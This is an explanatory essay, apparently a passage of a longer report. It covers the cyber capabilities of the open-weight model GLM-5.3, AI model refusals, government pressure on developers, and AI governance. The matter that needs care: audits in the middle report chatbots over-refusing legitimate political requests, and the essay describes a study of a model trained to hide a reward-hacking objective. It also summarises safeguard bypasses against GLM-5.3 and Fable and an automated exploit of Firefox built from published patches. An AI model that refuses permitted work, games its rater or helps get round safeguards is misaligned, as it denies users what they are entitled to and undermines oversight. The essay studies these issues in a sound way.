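*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company then published all 320 billion weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. This was a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### How dangerous GLM-5.3 proved in tests

On 17 September, CAISI published an assessment that called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic followed with its own tests on 29 September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*). Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts, their success rates were 12% and 14%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

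Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, which never worked on the protected Claude models they tested. The exact success rate matters less than it would for a closed model, because people who have the weights can remove the safeguards. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased attackers' abilities, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

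Anthropic had commercial reasons to publish these results. GLM-5.3 competes with its products, and evidence that a rival is dangerous also supports Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview. The company also chose and ran the tests itself. Still, other testers agreed that the model was unusually capable. Irregular, a security research firm, found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

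It is less certain that GLM-5.3 had fully caught up with Mythos Preview. Barry's estimate of a six- to seven-month lag, counted back from GLM-5.3's release, points to January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 failed at most complex attacks, even though it could write individual exploits.

### What happened after the release

On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Nathan Lambert argued that the warnings had been exaggerated. He accepted that GLM-5.3 had reached the level people feared in Mythos Preview, but saw little public evidence that much had changed. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected more security incidents in that case, but thought they would have sped up an existing trend rather than created a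 new kind of danger.

Later that month, people disclosed so many critical software flaws that the period became known as "Black October". One flaw was in GitLab, a service programmers use to store and share code, and another was called PHP2Shell. The Wall Street Journal reported that specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. On 29 October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

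Lambert (2026) returned to the subject the next day in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by the earlier article but admitted that he was nervous about it and was not a cyber expert. He no longer thought "fine" was clearly the right word, because the software industry would have to make expensive changes to how it works. He still distinguished this from the collapse of public infrastructure. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos, and Lambert still thought such language was exaggerated.

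It's hard to say what would falsify either side's view, although Lambert had called the warnings about open models a falsifiable prediction. The words "fine" and "disaster" don't specify how many hospitals would have to close or how much money criminals would have to steal. Lambert conceded that he should have been more specific. A few weeks of news would also be too little to test predictions about a change that could take years.

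The October disclosures don't show that open-weight models caused more attacks. A disclosure means that someone found a flaw, and often that a repair is coming. Defenders using Mythos, OpenAI's models or GLM-5.3 could have produced much of the increase in disclosures, and Lambert's account doesn't connect the flaws to any one model. He also thought cryptocurrency thefts were a poor measure of new harm because the industry has had so many.

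Few reports link actual attacks to open-weight models. Blanco, citing Lambert, found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. In August the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios, which didn't name the model. An agent, a program that directs a model and gives it tools, can be open source even if the model is closed, so the report doesn't establish that the attackers used open weights.

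However, the absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety. When Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude in 2025, Anthropic found them through its records. Nobody keeps such records for a model that an attacker runs on their own computer. An investigator might recover the stolen files and malicious programs without learning which model the attacker had used.

### An experiment with Firefox

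Epoch AI tested what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3. When programmers fix a flaw in an open-source program, the repaired code is often public for days or weeks before ordinary users receive the update. An attacker who compares the old and new code can find the flaw and use it against anyone who doesn't yet have the update. This used to take considerable time and skill.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could do this on its own. It compromised all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information available when each version came out. A user who merely visited a prepared website could lose private files. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

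The Epoch team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preparation and earlier trials, so an attacker starting from nothing would probably have needed more than $1,000. The team spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser without success. None of the companies through which the team used GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, blocked its requests. The team had described the work as a security exercise, but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would.

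For the most recent versions of Firefox, the model also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The team reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October version. An open-weight model thus helped protect Firefox's users, but only because the team reported the flaw.

Mozilla repaired 271 flaws with Mythos Preview's help in the spring, yet GLM-5.3 could still break into its browser in the autumn. The repairs left attackers fewer flaws to choose from, but a head start can't protect software against flaws that the first search missed or that programmers introduce later.

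The experiment also shows that repairing thousands of flaws in a hurry has a drawback, because each published repair can point attackers to a flaw in software people are still using. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep repairs private until they can ship them, and ship them sooner. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, which may be too slow against an attack that takes two days to prepare. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

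### What a few months are worth

A simple calculation shows how much a delay could achieve. Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in the world's software, and defenders fix half of the remaining ones every three months. After *t* months, the share they have fixed is

1 − 2^(−*t*/3)

With a four-month lead, defenders fix about 60% of the flaws before attackers get an equally capable open-weight model, leaving about 400. A seven-month lead raises the share fixed to about 80% and halves the number left to about 200.

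If the remaining flaws are all equally hard to find, an attacker takes on average two and a half times as long to find one after the four-month lead and five times as long after the seven-month lead. This slows attackers considerably, but a patient one will still find a flaw, as in Anderson's model of software testing.

The result depends heavily on how fast defenders fix flaws. The table compares the three-month assumption with a slower one, in which defenders need a year to fix half of the flaws.

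| Lead over attackers | Fixed if half go every 3 months | Fixed if half go every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 10% | 3% |
| 4 months | 60% | 21% |
| 7 months | 80% | 33% |

A seven-month lead at the slower repair rate achieves much less than a four-month lead at the faster rate. A developer that withholds a model could therefore do more good by paying for repairs than by waiting a few more months. Z.ai's two-week delay did little at either rate, although its partners could begin looking for the worst flaws.

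Neither rate is a forecast. Some of the companies in Project Glasswing may have fixed their flaws faster than the three-month assumption, while the open-source figures from September suggest a far slower rate than either. Those figures include minor or mistaken findings, so they probably understate progress on serious flaws.

The calculation also treats a flaw as harmless once someone has written a repair. A hospital that installs updates twice a year stays exposed for months after that, and in the meantime an attacker may learn about the flaw from the repair itself. For such organisations, the useful lead is the time left after they install the update, which could be none.

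This reasoning applies to dangers that defenders can list and remove one by one. In biology, a seven-month lead might cover only the start of work on a vaccine.

### Whether export controls can reach published weights

Some governments might try to lengthen the lead by law. An export control requires a company to get a licence before it sends a product or technology abroad, or sometimes before it shares the technology with a foreigner inside the country. The American government can enforce an export control on a hosted model because the developer can switch off access, as Anthropic did when it received an order in June 2026.

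No one can switch off a published model centrally. Once people in many countries have copies, governments can use a licence requirement to punish those who share the file openly, but they can't retrieve it from those who keep it.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at points where someone can stop a transfer. The clearest such point is the developer, before it publishes a model. The US government can require American companies to test a model or apply for a licence before release, but it has no comparable authority over a company in Beijing.

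Restricting exports of computer chips could also delay the next open-weight model from abroad, because developers need large numbers of chips to train a leading model. It would do less to prevent misuse of models already published, which attackers can run on rented hardware.

Lawfare published a more pessimistic view in July, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from malicious people "an unwinnable battle" and urging governments to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It argued that governments should put less effort into export bans and guardrails and more into securing government and private systems. The measured gaps suggest that this goes a little too far, because even a few months allowed some defenders to make thousands of repairs. But the delay helps only if defenders use it to make repairs, so restricting models and securing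 systems work best together.

A rule that binds only American developers might not lengthen the lead. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026. If the government had forbidden this, anyone could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, the most capable open-weight model, which had been public for nearly four weeks and was about three months ahead of Ergo by Raschka's measure.

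## What has happened where few decide what AI may say

Anyone who can keep attackers from using a model can also decide what everyone else gets from it. Critics of concentrated control fear that those in charge will make mistakes, give in to pressure or abuse their position. Events since 2024 partly test those fears, both for companies that set their own rules and for governments that pressure them.

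### What chatbots refuse to discuss

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, audits how chatbots handle political disputes. Its first audit, *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, came out in February 2024. The chatbots refused more than 40% of the audit's requests and often agreed to argue only one side of a question.

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version for the think tank in August and September 2025. They sent eight models the same 64 requests, 24 for the arguments behind a controversial view and 40 for a Facebook post promoting one. The topics included transgender athletes, the origin of Covid-19 and who is to blame for the war in Ukraine. The researchers left out anything illegal or dangerous, so none of the refusals protected anyone from a weapon or a cyberattack. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contradicted the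 request, but not if it complied and added counterarguments.

| Model | Arguments supplied | Facebook posts written | All requests | All requests, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| Meta's Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
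| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | Not tested |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 | 75% | 40% | 53% | Not tested |

(The 2024 column gives the scores of the same companies' earlier models.)

Google and Anthropic had been far more restrictive the year before, which suggests that many of their earlier refusals served no safety purpose they considered essential. The smaller gaps in the table, such as GPT-5 answering four more requests than Claude, mean little because the researchers sent each request only once, in English. They also chose the topics by agreement among themselves and used more requests than in 2024. Some reluctance to write Facebook posts is defensible, since a propagandist might want thousands of them.

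The audit is also relevant to the fear that every provider will make the same mistake. Grok answered all 64 requests, so a user who could choose any chatbot could have got an answer to each of them. A user of a bank's or a school's chatbot cannot choose, because the organisation has picked the model.

The companies' written rules did worse than their models. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues borrowed a standard from human rights law, under which a restriction on speech needs a clear public rule, a legitimate aim and a reason why a milder measure wouldn't work. Seven of the eight companies had rules on hateful content. Only Mistral listed precisely which groups its rule protected, and none explained its rule's legitimate aim. The same seven restricted disinformation, but OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba didn't define it. A user who gets a refusal under such a rule can't tell whether the model applied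 it correctly. Human rights law binds states, though, and a private company may have commercial reasons to be stricter.

### Grok's instructions

A developer can change a chatbot's behaviour by editing its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. The edit takes minutes, requires no retraining and affects every user.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had trouble with Grok's system prompt three times in 2025. In February, users discovered that it told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. In May, Grok started to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change, promised stricter review and began publishing the prompts. In July, after the company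 itself had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, the chatbot praised Hitler in public posts. xAI apologised and said the faulty instructions had been active for 16 hours.

The first two incidents are the known cases closest to abuse by insiders. If xAI's account is right, one person with the right access could change what millions read about the company's owner or about South Africa. Outsiders cannot check who made the changes or who knew about them. The July incident looks more like a mistake made through official channels, and it reached all users at once.

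Users noticed all three because the results were crude. An instruction to mention one politician's failures slightly more often than another's would have been much harder to spot.

### Images that Grok should have refused

Grok's next scandal came from too little restriction. From late December 2025, people on Musk's social network X asked Grok to alter photographs of women and children to make them appear undressed or in sexual poses, and Grok often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

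Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

The developer of this closed system had the means to prevent the misuse, but its control protected nobody while it chose not to act. Still, regulators knew whom to hold responsible, and X could change the service for all its users within weeks. Nobody can make such a change for everyone who uses open-weight image generators for the same purpose.

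The case also shows a weakness in audits that reward willingness to answer. In October 2025, Grok had placed first in the Future of Free Speech's ranking, which measured political speech and gave no credit for refusing harmful requests.

### Censorship that travels

China is the clearest known case of a state shaping what AI systems say. Chinese law gives the state close control over what chatbots may say, and the effect shows in the 2025 audit, where DeepSeek and Qwen were the only models that refused to supply arguments. Going by the percentages in the table, DeepSeek refused five times out of 24 and Qwen six. All the refusals concerned subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre, the treatment of Uyghurs and Xi Jinping's consolidation of power.

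Both companies publish their models' weights, so outsiders can run a model on their own machines without the company's filters and see which refusals the model itself has learned. They can also remove those refusals. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had fine-tuned on some 40,000 prompts to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. Perplexity reported, from its own tests, that the model answered such questions without losing reasoning ability.

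Undoing censorship this way has limits. Most people use DeepSeek through its app and never see an altered copy. Slanted answers are harder to detect than refusals. The freedom to fine-tune a model also lets criminals remove its refusals about weapons, just as it lets others remove political ones.

American models can also reproduce other countries' limits on speech. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports a March 2026 test of ten models. The board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about posts, asked each model for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) punish people for criticising the authorities. The other five (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The researchers sent their requests in English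 from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply.

On average, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones, but the rates varied widely.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
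| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had a wider gap than either DeepSeek model. Two Google models behaved quite differently from each other, so Google probably did not simply have a policy of sparing authoritarian governments. The board could not determine the cause. A model might learn from its training data that criticising the Thai king is dangerous, or its developer might have trained it to be careful about protests. PBS reports that other researchers, from American universities, found a related problem in other languages, where governments influence much of the text that models learn from.

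The board's results are therefore evidence that a state's rules are spreading abroad by mistake. They don't show that any government asked for this. They also cover only direct requests for political criticism. When the researchers asked for a yes-or-no opinion on a leader, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of countries.

### The American government as a customer

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts answers. Agencies must write the truthfulness and neutrality requirements into contracts and can charge a supplier the cost of removing a model that violates them.

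The order covers only what the government buys. A company could sell agencies a separate version, but keeping one model for all customers is cheaper, so the government's preferences could reach the public too. It is hard to establish whether this has happened, because companies were loosening their models' political refusals before the order. The order also allows a supplier to prove its neutrality by disclosing system prompts, specifications and test results, and directs officials to avoid demanding the model weights where practicable. This is a modest form of outside inspection, although the government doing the inspecting also has political preferences.

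A much harsher dispute began in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on Claude. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using it for autonomous lethal weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused. In early March Hegseth declared the company's products a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered their removal within 180 days.

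Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. She found that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier but that the broad measures against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless" (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). She noted that the Pentagon had continued to seek work with the company it called a danger. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic.

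In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It rejected the claim of retaliation. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

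People who fear concentrated control can draw opposite lessons from this. A government punished a company for its usage policy, which is the pressure critics predict. But the company was also telling an elected government how its army could use a product, and some people will find that just as troubling. Lin's distinction between declining to buy and punishing the seller addresses part of that second worry, because it leaves the army free to choose another model. Anthropic kept its two limits but says the designation cost it billions of dollars. A smaller company might have given way without the public ever hearing about it.

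### Licensing without published rules

Days before the export-control order of June 2026, Trump signed an executive order setting up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing the most capable models before release. Just Security pointed out that the framework order disclaimed any mandatory licence, and argued that the president could not have created one without Congress or an existing law.

The government then used an existing law to bar foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic". A service that doesn't know its users' nationality can hardly obey such a ban without shutting down. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and restored them on 1 July. By then Z.ai had released GLM-5.2, so the order did not keep capable models from foreigners for long. PYMNTS reported that in late June the administration also pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small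 group of partners that officials had approved. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), said outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, or whether a company under review may share a model with other governments. The campaign group Protect Democracy has gone to court to obtain the document (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

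Critics with different politics describe the framework in nearly the same words. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls it "voluntary" in name only. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a group friendlier to the technology industry, had called it de facto involuntary licensing in June.

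The government had a serious reason to act, since someone had reportedly got past Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks. But it didn't base its restriction on a clear public rule, which is the first test Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues apply to companies. A company that doesn't know the rule has to guess what officials want, which encourages it to be cautious about anything that might annoy them. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described the same uncertainty about a series of interventions in individual companies.

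In this case the state decided who could use a model at all. There is no public evidence that officials used the reviews to change what a model says about politics, but outsiders can't rule it out as long as the framework stays secret.

### Fears without a known case

Nobody has publicly identified a commercial model that insiders secretly trained to serve them, and no group has used AI to seize power. Grok's altered prompts favoured the company's owner, but they were plain text that users could get the model to repeat. A loyalty trained into the weights would leave no such text, and its makers would want to hide it, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that none exists.

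The cases also don't show leading companies using safety rules to shut out competitors. In June the government restricted Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies critics most often accuse of wanting such rules.

No test has found all the leading providers refusing the same legitimate political request. In both the 2025 audit and the Oversight Board's study, at least one model answered every request in the categories where refusals varied most. Security work may be different, since several hosted models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack on it.

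### Published rules and appeals

The Model Spec, which OpenAI first published in 2024, sets out how the company's models should behave and whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic rewrote in January 2026, explains the reasons for its rules at more length. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

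When a company publishes its rules for a model, outsiders can compare the model's behaviour with them. That would have helped in the Oversight Board's study, where some models said they had a policy against criticising named leaders such as Xi Jinping, then wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles. The board could find no such policies. It warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal is unreliable, so users need the company's rules to check it.

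A company can change the rules it publishes for its AI, and publishing them doesn't ensure that the AI follows them. Anthropic says its constitution covers its general-purpose models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. xAI was already publishing Grok's prompts when Grok praised Hitler. The published prompts helped outsiders find the faulty instruction, but only after the posts had appeared.

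Appeals are less developed. A company with good lawyers can take a government to court, as Anthropic did twice. But someone whose question a chatbot refuses usually gets no reason and has nobody to appeal to, and OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed identity check for its cyber programme. The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or a government's request has affected an answer, and to publish how they respond to government requests. Meta set a precedent in 2024 when, on the board's advice, it began telling users whether it had removed their posts because a government asked.

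A full appeal for each refusal would be impractical for a service that handles millions of requests a day. Companies could more easily review a sample of refusals, publish the error rate, and reserve individual appeals for people who lose an account or fail a check.

### Audits for hidden loyalties

Published rules can't reveal a loyalty that insiders have secretly trained into a model, so someone has to examine the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this can work. They trained a model to pursue the secret aim of getting high scores by exploiting known errors in the system that rated its answers. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, without telling them what to look for.

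Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden aim by studying its activations, its answers and the data. The fourth team could only send the model requests, and did not find it. This supports the view that outside auditors need deep access to find the most worrying kind of abuse, and that they can do this work without anyone releasing the model to the public.

The experiment was small, and the teams knew there was something to find. A real conspirator would also try to remove the clues, starting with the training data. And the audit has to cover the copy people use, since an insider could show auditors one model and run another.

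### Filters whose policy the user writes

Another way to limit a developer's power is to let other people write the rules. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models for classifying text. Whoever runs the models supplies the rules as part of the input, so changing the rules doesn't require retraining, as it does with an ordinary classifier.

Suppose a newspaper wants to filter readers' comments. Its editors write a policy in plain English that defines a threat, gives a few borderline examples and says that quoting someone else's threat is allowed. The newspaper's software sends the model this policy with each comment. The model reasons in writing about whether the comment breaks the policy, then returns a verdict with its reasoning. The software then publishes the comment, hides it or passes it to a person. If the filter hides too many quotations, the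 editors rewrite a sentence of the policy, and the change applies to the next comment. A support group for victims of stalking could run the same model with a stricter policy.

OpenAI acknowledged that a model that reasons about every text is slow and expensive to run on heavy traffic, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

The Oversight Board's study gives an idea of how well such filters can work. To sort 13,524 answers into refusals and fulfilled requests, the researchers used CoPE, another model that applies a policy written by its user. They wrote a separate policy for each of their seven kinds of request and revised it until the results matched human labels. On 390 new answers, the filter's labels matched human labels 97% of the time. At that rate it would mislabel about 400 of the full set. That would hardly affect an average,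 but it could matter a good deal to 400 people if a filter wrongly removed their comments. The task was also easier than most, since refusals are usually explicit.

User-written filters suit topics on which communities reasonably differ, such as swearing or political satire. But they can only add restrictions, so if the main model refuses to write a protest flyer, a filter can't produce one. They also don't stop an attacker who runs a model alone and can leave the filters out. For help with weapons, someone still has to set minimum restrictions that users can't loosen.

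### Who controls the controllers

In October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic filed papers that show who formally controls the company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Buyers of ordinary shares divide the other 49.9%, and Anthropic warns them in the filing that they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote.

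The founders' share of the vote is actually larger, because they also own ordinary shares. Each has about 240 million, for a total of 1.68 billion. Another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in all. The founders therefore own about a tenth of the shares, and a tenth of the remaining 49.9% of the vote brings their total to about 55%. The true figure is higher, since many of the 17 billion shares carry no vote.

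According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to protect its mission, elects four of the company's seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. The founders therefore do not choose most of the board. The trustees choose their own successors. The four trustees serving in October were the head of a health charity, the head of a national-security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

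The trust's independence in a serious conflict is uncertain. Earlier in the year, Fortune (2026) described a paper that noted that a large enough majority of investors could end the arrangement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing that the founders could still overrule the trust if the employees sided with them. He also thought the trust looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

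Under this structure, Amazon and Google own about 28% of Anthropic between them but have no general vote, so they can't use their shares to make it loosen a safeguard that costs them business. They may still have influence through their contracts to supply computing power. Outsiders can enforce few limits on the founders' power. If the founders disagree and no majority forms, their special share follows the public's votes, and it lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Until then, a shareholder who thinks Claude refuses too much or too little can sell the shares, and a user can switch to another model.
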